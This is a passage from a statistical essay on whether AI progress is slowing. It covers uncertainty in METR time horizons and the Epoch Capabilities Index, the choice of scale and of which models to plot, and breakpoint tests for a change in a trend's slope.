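| Four times as long | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Twice as long | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| The same length | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Half as long | 1.9 | 7.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours on a suite whose longest tasks took a little over 20, which puts it near the third row. Its published interval is 3.6 doublings wide, close to the width calculated there. The match is partly luck. Long tasks are scarcer than the calculation assumes, which should widen the interval, but a family of several tasks carries more information than a single task, which should narrow it. Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured.

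METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 because most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. By February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged version as nearly saturated too. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted a warning from METR's David Rein about the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

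Running out of tasks can hide a plateau. Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the measured time horizon rose from about five hours to about 12, or 1.3 doublings. Doubling every four months would have added 0.6 doublings in that time. But the error on Opus 4.6 alone is about 0.9 doublings, so on these figures the model could have been no better than its predecessor or several times as capable. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this because part of the error is common to both models.

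It can also create a plateau. With 230 tasks spread evenly over 16 doublings, doubling a model's time horizon in the middle of the range means passing about 14 more tasks. If the suite ends at 16 hours, going from a time horizon of 16 hours to 32 means passing only six more, and going from 32 to 64 means passing four more. Broken tasks can cap a time horizon, just as they cap a benchmark score. If six of the tasks were impossible, a model that passed all the others would get a time horizon of around 64 hours with β still at 0.6, and no later model could score higher.

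### The harder tasks of November 2026

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours among public AI models, well above the 16 hours at which METR had stopped trusting the older suite.

The best AI models' time horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to an estimated 27 hours, or about 4.8 doublings. Over the 20 months to the report's publication, that is one doubling every 4.2 months, slower than the 3.6 months METR reported for the trend. The two figures need not conflict. If the 27-hour model came out three months before the report, the two-point calculation also gives 3.6 months. If the model's true time horizon were half or twice the estimate, the calculation over 20 months would give one doubling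 every 5.3 or 3.5 months. A trend line fitted to many models depends much less on the last one.

Changing the tasks also makes it harder to compare new results with old ones. If the new tasks are easier or harder for AI models than their human times suggest, the chart can bend where the suites meet. The safest remedy is to run the older models on the new tasks. When METR changed suites in January, it did not re-test models from before 2023, so it combined their old estimates with new ones for later models. The combined series had a doubling time of 196 days, the same as the old series, though it fitted a straight line slightly less well. This is reassuring about the long-run average, but it is a weak test of whether the pace changed in the last few months of the series.

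Some of the new tasks have no automatic scoring. In one, METR asked AI models to design evaluations, and its researchers judged the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a rating of "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A count of useful designs would have stayed at zero and missed this improvement. AI models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

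### How much the estimates depend on the analysis

The bootstrap captures the uncertainty from which tasks happen to be in the suite, but it treats the shape of the curve and the human completion times as fixed. Barry examined both in a research note on modelling assumptions that METR published in March 2026.

The logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. For an AI model with a time horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the curve puts the chance of failing a one-minute task at about 0.3%, but AI models sometimes fail such tasks for trivial reasons. One such failure counts about eight times as much against the fit as a pass or fail on a 12-hour task, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to give the failure a higher probability. This lowers the 80% time horizon and raises the 50% time horizon.

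Barry demonstrated the effect by changing every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record. Its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

Barry then fitted a range of other curves. Some allowed a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, and others assumed no particular formula. For recent AI models, these alternatives lowered the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% one by up to 100%. To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian likewise found that the common slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

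The choice of tasks can affect a time horizon as much as the curve does. Opus 4.6's time horizon drops when the public tasks are removed, and the machine-learning tasks behind this drop were four research problems from a set called RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 passed between 0 and 50% of its attempts at each of the four, and Opus 4.6 passed 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry's explanation is that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems and that a few such tasks can change a time horizon a lot.

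Measurements of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error but leaves a bias at the top of the range. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated, so the time horizons of the best AI models are probably overestimated too.

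To estimate this bias, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, refitted the curves on 200 noisy data sets at each noise level, and extended the trend back to zero noise. For example, if doubling the noise variance raises the time horizon by 43%, removing the noise should lower it by 30%. Barry's central estimate for frontier AI models was a reduction of about 30%, but Barry could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. A cruder check, capping all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent time horizons by 10 to 15%.

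ErnestScribbler reexamined the human completion times in November 2026. METR's averages leave out people who gave up or got the answer wrong. Accounting for their attempts makes tasks look longer and raises time horizons by 28 to 47%. Carrying the uncertainty in human times through the calculation widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The squares of independent errors add, so the added error is a little over half as large as the one METR already reports.

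Converted to doublings, and to months at four months per doubling, the effects on the 50% time horizon compare as follows:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent AI models | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other success curves | Up to 35% lower | Up to −0.6 | Up to 2.5 |
| Private tasks only (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | −0.7 | 3 |
| Noise in task lengths removed | About 30% lower (0 to 60%) | −0.5 (0 to −1.3) | 2 (0 to 5) |
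| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower | About −0.2 | Under 1 |
| Failed human attempts counted | 28 to 47% higher | +0.4 to +0.6 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Systematic error in human times | Factor of 2.3 either way | ±1.2 | 5 |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would double-count. Most of Barry's alternatives stayed inside METR's published intervals, which reflects the width of the intervals as much as the stability of the estimates. Most of the alternatives also lowered the latest time horizons, which matters for measuring a slowdown.

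### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All these analyses treat each doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the results of 26 AI models. They replaced log₂ t in METR's formula with f(log₂ t), a flexible curve fitted to the data that could never slope downwards. The more elaborate of their two statistical models also gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for AI models.

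The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. A 30-minute task is therefore only slightly harder for an AI model than a 2-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons from the new statistical models predicted held-out results better than those from the straight-line version, most clearly for AI models with time horizons in or near the flat stretch.

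This can make the pace on the chart change even when AI models improve at a constant rate. Suppose steady improvement normally doubles the time horizon every four months, but each doubling in the flat stretch takes only a quarter of the usual improvement. The 3.9 doublings from 2 to 30 minutes would then take about four months instead of 16, and the chart would show a burst of progress followed by an apparent slowdown. METR's straight-line fit draws on tasks of all lengths, which blurs this pattern but does not remove it.

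GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes, and the best AI models had reached about an hour by March 2025. An analyst who uses those two years as the earlier rate is therefore counting some doublings that required smaller increases in difficulty. This biases the comparison towards finding a slowdown, and a speed-up after 2024 would be, if anything, larger when measured by difficulty. Comparisons within the period since early 2025 avoid the problem, provided the curve stays straight for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking this whenever a suite adds longer tasks, as METR's did in November. If human time understates the difficulty of the new tasks, steady progress would look like a slowdown.

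### Errors that cancel in the slope

The formula for the slope of a trend line shows why an error common to all AI models leaves the doubling time unchanged. With yᵢ for the logarithm of each AI model's time horizon, tᵢ for its release date and t̄ for the average date, the slope is

b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

An error that adds the same amount c to every yᵢ adds cΣ(tᵢ − t̄) to the numerator of the slope formula. This sum is zero because the differences from the average date cancel out, so the slope stays the same. This is why ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 hardly affects the doubling time.

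When two AI models are tested on the same tasks, some of the error from the choice of tasks cancels in the gap between them, as in a paired comparison of benchmark scores. METR runs its bootstrap separately for each AI model, so the published intervals do not show how much of the error is shared. If each model's estimate has a standard error of 0.58 doublings and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gap has a standard error of 0.58 doublings, compared with 0.82 if the errors were independent. Shared error also explains how points with very wide intervals can lie close to a straight line. To estimate the error of the slope, an analyst should draw one random set of tasks, refit all the AI models on it, fit the trend, and repeat.

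Errors that grow with capability distort the trend instead of canceling out. METR corrected an error of this kind in March 2026. Its curve-fitting procedure included a penalty on steep curves, left in by accident, that made all the curves too flat. This lowered the estimated time horizons of weak AI models and raised those of strong ones, so the trend looked steeper than it was. The choice of curve also affects the estimates for recent AI models most.

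The same error distorts growth rates more over short periods than long ones. Suppose that in the imagined series, which grows by three doublings a year, the choice of curve overstates the latest time horizon by 0.6 doublings, and that the whole error built up during the last year. The true gain that year was 2.4 doublings, so the doubling time was five months instead of four, and someone reading the chart would miss a 20% slowdown. Over four years and 12 doublings, the same error changes the average pace by only about 5%. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time changed by less than 10% therefore supports the long-run trend, but a comparison of the last year with the one before may be less reliable.

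The bias that ErnestScribbler could not test would have the opposite effect. If the people who attempted 16-hour tasks worked 1.5 times as fast as those who attempted one-hour tasks, the recorded times for the long tasks would be too short. A rise in time horizon from one hour to 16, which is four doublings, would appear as 3.4 doublings, and a doubling time of four months would appear as 4.7 months.

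Better time horizons also don't settle what kind of curve the trend follows. In Moss's reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four growth shapes fit the data about equally well.

### Where the uncertainty in the ECI comes from

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar S-shaped curve, but without human times to fix the scale. If C is an AI model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty and k its steepness, the expected score s satisfies

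log(s / (1 − s)) = k(C − D)

All three quantities on the right are unknown, and Epoch AI estimates them from overlapping results. Suppose AI models A and B scored 50% and 73% on benchmark X, a gap of one unit on the logarithmic scale. If X has a steepness of 0.1, B is 10 points above A. If B and a newer model C scored 50% and 73% on benchmark Y, which has the same steepness, C is another 10 points higher. The index places C 20 points above A even though the two never took the same test.

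Errors accumulate along such a chain. If each gap has an independent standard error of two points, the gap between A and C has a standard error of 2.8 points. The steepness is also an estimate. If Y's steepness were really 0.08, the gap between B and C would be 12.5 points, and progress would appear to have sped up even though no test score had changed. As with time horizons, an error that shifts the whole scale doesn't change the slope, but an error that stretches only the part of the scale where the new AI models lie can look like a change of pace.

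On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1 and 200 independent questions, a score of 50% estimates an AI model's ability with a standard error of 1.4 points. At a score of 5% or 95%, the standard error is 3.2 points. Old models score near zero on new benchmarks and new models score near 100% on old ones, so comparing the two periods depends on the few benchmarks that measure both old and new models precisely.

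The index is therefore least certain in its early part. GPT-4's range of uncertainty is 18 points wide, while o1's is less than four. The central estimates rose by 9.4 points a year from GPT-4 to o1, but the rise would be 15.8 points a year with GPT-4 at the bottom of its range and 5.5 with GPT-4 at the top. From o1 to Gemini 3 Pro, the index rose by about 12.8 points a year. Judging by these three models alone, the pace could have more than doubled or fallen by a fifth. Epoch AI used far more models when it dated a speed-up in several measures to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

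Epoch AI has since moved the index to a Bayesian statistical model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the benefits are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between AI models. A Bayesian fit produces many plausible versions of the whole index, each with a score for every AI model. An analyst can calculate the gap between two AI models, or the slope of the trend, in each version and see how much it varies. Errors common to all the scores in a version cancel in this calculation, but a reader who has only a separate range for each AI model can't cancel them.

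## Choosing the scale and the AI models that make up the trend

Two analysts with the same scores and error bars can still disagree about whether progress is slowing if they plot the scores in different units or fit the trend line to different AI models.

### One series on four scales

Take six AI models that come out four months apart and lie exactly on the trend line of the imagined series. With a β of 0.6, METR's curve gives the share of tasks of any one length that each of them would complete:

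| Month | Time horizon | Doublings since the start | Accuracy on 1-hour tasks | Accuracy on 32-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 50.0% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1 | 64.6% | 8.3% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 | 76.9% | 14.2% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 3 | 85.8% | 23.1% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 4 | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| 20 | 32 hours | 5 | 95.3% | 50.0% |

All four columns are correct, but they show different trends. Progress measured in hours speeds up, with gains growing from one hour to 16, while progress measured in doublings is steady. Accuracy on one-hour tasks improves more and more slowly, with gains shrinking from 15 percentage points to under four. Accuracy on 32-hour tasks improves faster and faster, with gains growing from under four points to 15.

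The choice of scale can also hide a slowdown. If the doubling time lengthens from four months to six after the last row, the time horizon grows from 32 hours to about 51 in the next four months. That gain of 19 hours is larger than the previous gain of 16, even though the number of doublings per month has fallen by a third.

### Lewis's argument that no scale has equal units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure settles which column is right. A claim about slowing compares gains at different levels, so it needs units that mean the same at every level, as degrees Celsius do. Test scores show which of two AI models is better, but they show how much better only if the score almost exactly tracks what the test measures, and what the test measures almost exactly tracks the capability people care about.

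Lewis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which has a time horizon of 719 minutes, against 293 for Opus 4.5. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5, which few people would accept. Lewis suspects that time horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs multiplies as tasks get harder, so steady gains in ability would look exponential in hours. On METR's suite, each doubling of the time horizon also corresponds to solving about 6% more of the tasks, so a chart in doublings looks much like a chart of raw scores.

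The ECI's units come from the S-shaped curve. On any benchmark, a rise from 50% to 88% counts as twice as large as a rise from 27% to 50%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* without assuming anything about how capability changes over time, so a straight trend is not built in. But the size of a unit depends on the curve's shape and on the assumption that every benchmark shares that shape. Lewis accepts that swapping one reasonable shape for another would change only the details. Without a common shape, however, the results would determine only the order of the AI models.

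Lewis is more concerned that the benchmarks change along with the AI models. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. The speed-up that Epoch AI found in 2024 might partly reflect this change in the tests. METR's suite similarly joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, so the two measures may share a distortion instead of confirming each other. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, because a real speed-up measured with steeper benchmarks would produce the same pattern. A change in the tests could also produce a false slowdown.

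Epoch AI takes the opposite view in its index's documentation, which describes the scale as linear, so that ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on it, and treats a change of slope as a change in the pace of progress. A commenter on Lewis's post replies more modestly that engineers rarely have a perfect scale. They list the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, and keep checking whether the measurements predict the outcomes.

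By that standard, a scale with a stated practical meaning is enough for many questions. Someone who asks when AI models will complete half of all week-long software tasks needs only one point on the scale, so its units don't have to be equal. Lewis also recommends asking specific questions, each with its own evidence. The objection defeats the general statement that "capability is growing more slowly". But the statement that time horizons on METR's tasks now double every six months instead of every four is true or false regardless of how much capability a doubling represents.

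### Claims that survive a change of scale

Suppose x is the score on one scale and y = g(x) is the score on another, where g is smooth and always rises. Then

dy/dt = g′(x) × dx/dt

d²y/dt² = g′(x) × d²x/dt² + g″(x) × (dx/dt)²

The first line shows that a plateau in x also appears in y, apart from noise and the flat stretches that a test's ceiling causes. A gradual slowdown in x may not appear in y, because the last term in the second line depends on how g curves and can bend a straight line upward or downward.

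A sudden break is an intermediate case. The score is the same just before and just after the break, so g′(x) is the same, and the slope falls by the same proportion on both scales. When the doubling time goes from four months to six, the growth rate drops by a third in both hours and doublings. But nobody can measure a slope at a single moment from noisy data, and the gain in hours still rose from 16 in the four months before the break to 19 in the four months after. An analyst therefore needs a scale on which the earlier trend is straight, so that any bend is a departure from that trend. For time horizons, that scale is doublings. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI model's ability without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR-style time horizons in doublings.

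Changing the scale also doesn't affect comparisons of how long different developers took to cover the same stretch of it, as long as the new scale keeps the AI models in the same order. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, OpenAI took 7.7 months to get from o1 to GPT-5. Chinese developers took 8.4 months to get from their first AI model above o1's score to their first above GPT-5's.

### Which AI models to plot

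Plotting every release gives the most points, about 230 in Epoch AI's list since 2023, but many of them provide little information about the frontier. On 18 September 2024 Alibaba released six sizes of its Qwen2.5-Coder model, which scored from 87 to 119 when the record was nearly 137. Models from one family also share data and methods, so their scores are not independent evidence.

A change in the mix of products can also change the slope. Suppose the best AI models gain 14 points a year and small, cheap versions always score ten points lower. If the small versions go from a third of releases to two-thirds within a year, the average score of new releases rises by only 10.7 points, and the trend would appear to have slowed by almost a quarter.

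A record series avoids this by keeping only AI models that beat every earlier one. It has far fewer points, and it cannot show a plateau on its own, because if progress stopped, no new records would appear and a line fitted to the old ones would keep its slope. To detect a plateau, the analyst also has to account for the time since the last record.

A series of flagship releases, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, includes disappointing ones, so it can flatten or fall. The points are also closer to independent, because whether an AI model is included doesn't depend on earlier scores. But someone has to decide what counts as a flagship, and developers change their naming schemes.

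Carrying the best score forward gives a value for every day and shows the wait for the next record as a flat line. The extra values add no information, and they give more weight to records that last longer. The result also depends on how often developers release models. The best available AI model is on average half a month old with monthly releases and three months old with releases every six months. Switching from monthly to six-monthly releases would lower the imagined series by about 0.6 doublings on the chart, even if the underlying pace stayed the same.

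Drawing straight lines between records removes most of this effect, which is why Epoch AI included it among the four selection rules in its study of acceleration. However, the value for any day between two records depends on the later record, so nobody could have known that value at the time. The line also has to stop at the latest record, which hides any current stall.

The slopes below come from applying these rules to Epoch AI's scores from 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026. The flagships, excluding minor variants, are OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 to GPT-5.5; Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5; and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro.

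| Rule | Values | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 13 | 14.2 |
| Flagship releases | 18 | 12.7 |
| Best score carried forward daily | 636 | 14.7 |
| Daily interpolation between records | 636 | 13.9 |

The slopes are fairly close, so the rule for choosing AI models has little effect on the estimated long-run pace, but it affects the apparent precision much more. Treating 636 daily values as independent, when they come from only 13 records, makes the standard error too small by a factor of about √(636/13), or 7. The scatter around the line is smaller for records (1.2 points) than for flagships (2.0 points), partly because a record series leaves out AI models that fell short. An analyst who uses the smaller figure will too readily mistake an ordinary weak release for a slowdown.

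### Lucky records

Suppose an AI model in the imagined series gets a score one doubling too high and sets a record. The trend takes four months to rise by one doubling, so AI models exactly on the trend will not beat that record for about four months. Progress looks stalled although its pace has not changed. If one AI model comes out each month, there is a 54% chance that none of the next three sets a record, compared with 0.3% after a record exactly on the trend line.

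Most records are partly due to luck, because a lucky AI model is more likely to set one. With monthly releases and a scatter of 0.5 doublings, about half of all releases set records, and these lie 0.3 doublings above the trend on average. If measurement error contributes 0.3 doublings to the scatter and real differences contribute 0.4, we would expect 0.3²/0.5², or 36%, of that excess to disappear on a retest. The rest is a real advantage over other AI models of the same date.

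A constant excess would not affect the slope, but the excess changes with the number of releases and the amount of noise. With two releases a month, it grows to almost 0.5 doublings, because more releases make a lucky high score more likely. A fall back to one release a month would lower the record series by about 0.15 doublings, or over two weeks of progress. Noise has a larger effect. If the scatter rises from 0.5 doublings to one, the average excess with monthly releases rises to 0.9 doublings, which adds two and a half months of false progress to the record series. A better test that brought the noise back down would produce a false slowdown of the same size.

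Opus 4.6's record estimate of 12 hours, which Cotra does not take literally, may be high by chance. Its gain over Opus 4.5 was about 0.7 doublings more than a four-month doubling time would have produced. If chance explains all of that excess, AI models on the trend would have needed almost three months to catch up to the record.

GPT-4 may be another. It began the longest period without much progress in the ECI, but its score in the September 2026 data, 126.2, was about three points above Epoch AI's trend line for the period before reasoning models. That line rose 6 points a year, so it would have taken six months to reach GPT-4's score. GPT-4's high starting point could therefore account for about half of the apparent plateau up to Claude 3 Opus. The 90% range for its score, 120.8 to 130.1, is too wide to tell whether GPT-4 was really above the trend or just measured too high.

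Retesting each record holder with new runs on new tasks, and plotting only the second score, would remove the measurement luck but not the real advantage.

### Missing and late AI models

Gaps in the data matter most at the end of a series, where people look for a slowdown. According to METR, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can come much later. Comparing METR's log of updates with Epoch AI's release dates gives a delay of 15 days for Opus 4.6, 36 for GPT-5.4, 55 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 77 for Gemini 3 Pro. On 1 January 2026, METR's chart included Opus 4.5 but neither Gemini 3 Pro nor GPT-5.2, though both were already public. The imagined series grows by 0.6 doublings in 77 days, enough to make the end of a chart look flat if the best AI model is missing.

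The AI models that never get a score are not a random sample. METR gives priority to models it evaluates for risks from autonomous AI. Leaving out weak models has little effect on a series of record scores, but leaving out the strongest ones because the tasks are too easy for them creates a false slowdown. Which models are missing also depends on the measure. METR's chart includes an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but Mythos had no official ECI score, according to a passage quoted in a discussion on Todd's blog. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, probably with more benchmarks, so its figures are not a direct substitute for the missing score.

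One missing model variant can determine whether the data show a new record. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the latest record score belongs to Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. Growth at 14 points a year would have added about three points in the 12 weeks since then. But GPT-5.5 Pro scored three points higher than the ordinary GPT-5.5, and the list has no Pro version of GPT-5.6. If a Pro version had the same advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 version on the list, it would have scored about 164 in July, a new record slightly above the trend line.

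Developers also have AI models that they have not released, so a public series may slow because they are holding models back and speed up when they release them. Outsiders can seldom check whether this is happening. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

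The trend can also depend on whether the horizontal axis shows training dates or release dates. A constant delay between training and release shifts every point to the right without changing the slope. But if the delay grows from two months to five over a year of training, developers release that year's AI models over 15 months instead of 12. The imagined series would then show 2.4 doublings a year instead of 3, a 20% slowdown in releases even though development hadn't slowed. Release dates are suitable for studying what the public can use. To measure how fast developers are improving their AI models, training dates are better, but developers often don't publish those dates. Release dates aren't always clear either. For example, Epoch AI's list dates the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to January 2024.

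### Choices to fix before looking at the results

The starting date alone can determine whether a recent trend counts as a slowdown. On its current test suite, METR found a doubling time of 196 days over all years and 131 days from 2023 onwards. A recent doubling time of 160 days would be a speed-up compared with the first figure but a slowdown compared with the second. The version of the test suite also matters, since the older one gave 165 days from 2023 onwards.

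An analyst with three scales, five ways of choosing points and two starting dates can run 30 versions of the same test. Many of these overlap, but even if they amount to only ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The stated error rate therefore no longer applies if the analyst chooses a version after seeing the chart.

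For the imagined series, a plan written in advance could set the scale as doublings of the 50% time horizon on one version of the task suite. It could include one flagship per launch from three named developers, whether or not the model set a record, and date each model by its first general release. The series could start in January 2024 and stop three months before the analysis, to leave time for late tests. If a flagship still had no score, the analyst would name it and repeat the test with a plausible low score and then a plausible high one. The analyst could also check the main result against a series of record-setting models and against other scales, and publish all the results together.

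## Testing a trend for a change of slope

Once the scale and the list of AI models are fixed, an analyst can ask whether one straight line describes the series or two lines with different slopes that meet at a break are needed. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because the extra freedom lets them follow random variation in the data. The analyst therefore tests whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would explain.

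### One line against two

Statisticians call the two-line fit a segmented regression. For a series y, such as time horizon in doublings, the equation is

y = a + bt + c·max(0, t − t₀)

Here t₀ is the date of the break. The last term is zero until then, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it. A negative c means a slowdown. If the doubling time of the imagined series lengthens from four months to six, b is 3 doublings a year and c is −1.

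For each fit, the analyst squares the distance of every point from the line and adds up the squares. This total is the residual sum of squares, or RSS. With n AI models, k coefficients in the two-line fit and q more than in the one-line fit, the test statistic is

F = ((RSS₁ − RSS₂) / q) / (RSS₂ / (n − k))

Suppose 16 flagship models come out two months apart, and the analyst tests for a break halfway through, at a date chosen before the results came in. Fitting one line gives an RSS of 4.8, and fitting two gives 3.2. The two-line fit has three coefficients, one more than the single line, which leaves 16 − 3 = 13 degrees of freedom, so F = 1.6 / (3.2/13) = 6.5. If the trend had not changed, F would exceed 4.7 only 5% of the time, so the change is significant at the 5% level. The estimated change in slope, c, is −1.66 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.65, which gives a 95% confidence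 interval from −3.1 to −0.3. If the earlier pace was three doublings a year, that interval runs from a complete stop to a slowdown of about 10%.

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the general test in 1960. It fits two unconnected lines, so both the level and the slope can change at the break. This adds two coefficients instead of one, and the F-test then assesses both changes together.

Both versions assume the date came from outside the series, for example from the start of an export rule or a published prediction. An analyst who chose the date after seeing a bend on the chart can't use the threshold of 4.7.

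### Searching for the break date

The date of a change in slope is usually unknown, so the analyst tests every possible date and keeps the one with the largest F statistic. The largest of many F values is higher than a typical one even when the trend is straight, so the threshold for significance has to be higher than for a single known date. The increase is smaller than for the same number of independent tests, because breaks a month apart produce nearly the same fit.

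A formula by the statistician Robert Davies gives approximate thresholds for two lines that meet. The figures here assume evenly spaced releases, independent errors and a search over the middle 80% of the period:

| AI models | 5% threshold for F, date fixed in advance | 5% threshold for F, date searched for |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 10.8 |
| 16 | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 40 | 4.1 | 7.4 |

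If the analyst had found the break in the 16 flagships by searching, an F of 6.5 would no longer be significant, because chance alone would produce an F that large about 10% of the time.

Econometricians call this search the sup-F test, and Donald Andrews published its standard thresholds in 1993. When two coefficients can change and the search excludes the first and last 15% of dates, F has to reach about 5.9 instead of 3.0. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks in 1998. One form of their procedure finds the best single break, then tests the stretches on either side for another, and stops when no further break is significant. Every stretch needs enough points for this to work, and two breaks in a series of 17 AI models leave an average of only five or six points per stretch.

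Andrews's thresholds are for long series in which the explanatory variables do not trend. A capability series is short, and its explanatory variable is time itself, which does nothing but trend. The better course is to simulate the threshold for the series at hand:

1. Fit one line to the real data and note its slope and scatter.
2. Generate an artificial series with the same release dates, made of that line plus random deviations. The deviations can come from a bell curve or from reshuffling the real ones.
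3. Run the whole analysis on the artificial series, including the search for a date, and record the largest F.
4. Repeat this at least 2,000 times. The threshold is the value that only 5% of the artificial series exceed, and the p-value is the share with an F above the real one.

With 2,000 repetitions, a p-value of 5% has a random error of about half a percentage point. If the real series includes only record-setting releases, step 2 has to generate all the releases and step 3 has to select the record-setting ones, because that selection also affects the shape of the series.

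### Two scans of the same AI models

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) ran a search of this kind on two measures of how well AI models design machine-learning experiments. In its tests, an AI model proposes experiments, a separate coding agent carries them out, and human experts do the same tasks for comparison. The first measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the AI model needed. The second, the performance multiplier, compares the quality of the final results regardless of computing time.

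Each scan included seventeen frontier models. For every release date with at least three models on each side, Jaffe and Sherburn fitted two unconnected lines and calculated F. They then repeated the scan on 3,000 artificial series.

For the compute multiplier, F peaked at 26.5 on 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2, and fewer than one in 1,000 artificial series reached that value. The doubling time fell from 14.0 months before the break to 3.0 months after it. For the performance multiplier, F peaked on the same date, at 7.2. If that date had been chosen in advance, the p-value would have been 0.8%. F also exceeded Andrews's significance threshold of 5.9. But the simulated p-value was 12%, so the fit remained a single line, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

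The date of the break in the compute multiplier is less certain than its existence. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs and searched for the break again, it fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of cases and at GPT-5.4 in 20%. Letting the date vary widens the 95% interval for the later doubling time from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0 months, so an interval that treats the best date as known is too narrow.

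Whether there was progress also depends on what is measured. On the same tasks, the same AI models became much faster at reaching a result, with no clear change in the quality of the result.

### The breaks of 2024

Epoch AI looked for a break in the trend in the best ECI score from December 2021 to December 2025. Of 149 AI models, 17 set a record. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles, fitted two joined lines at each, and kept the date with the lowest RSS, 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year before that date to 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

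To decide between one line and two, Epoch AI used information criteria instead of an F threshold. The Bayesian information criterion, BIC, is

BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln n

and the fit with the lower value wins. The first term rewards a close fit and the second charges for every coefficient. Here k counts the break date as well as the extra slope, so two lines cost 2 ln 17, or 5.7, more than one. The BIC was 47.0 for two lines and 50.4 for one. A related criterion, AIC, charges 2 per coefficient instead of ln n, and it also favoured two lines, by 43.6 to 48.8. In its later study of four measures, Epoch AI instead compared curves by how well each predicted data it had not yet seen.

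Neither AIC nor BIC holds false positives to 5%. With 17 AI models, BIC prefers two lines to one whenever F exceeds about 5.5. By Davies's formula, that could happen up to 14% of the time on a straight trend, and the equivalent figure for AIC is up to 28%. Epoch AI's published AIC values imply an F of about 10, so its break is also significant at the 5% level. The p-value would be about 0.7% if the break date had been fixed in advance, and it is about 3% after allowing for the search for that date.

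A Bayesian analysis instead estimates how probable a break is, given the data and a prior probability. The difference in BIC converts into a Bayes factor, the number by which the data should multiply the prior odds of a break. Epoch AI put it at 5.7, which would raise a prior probability of 50% to 85%, or one of 25% to 66%.

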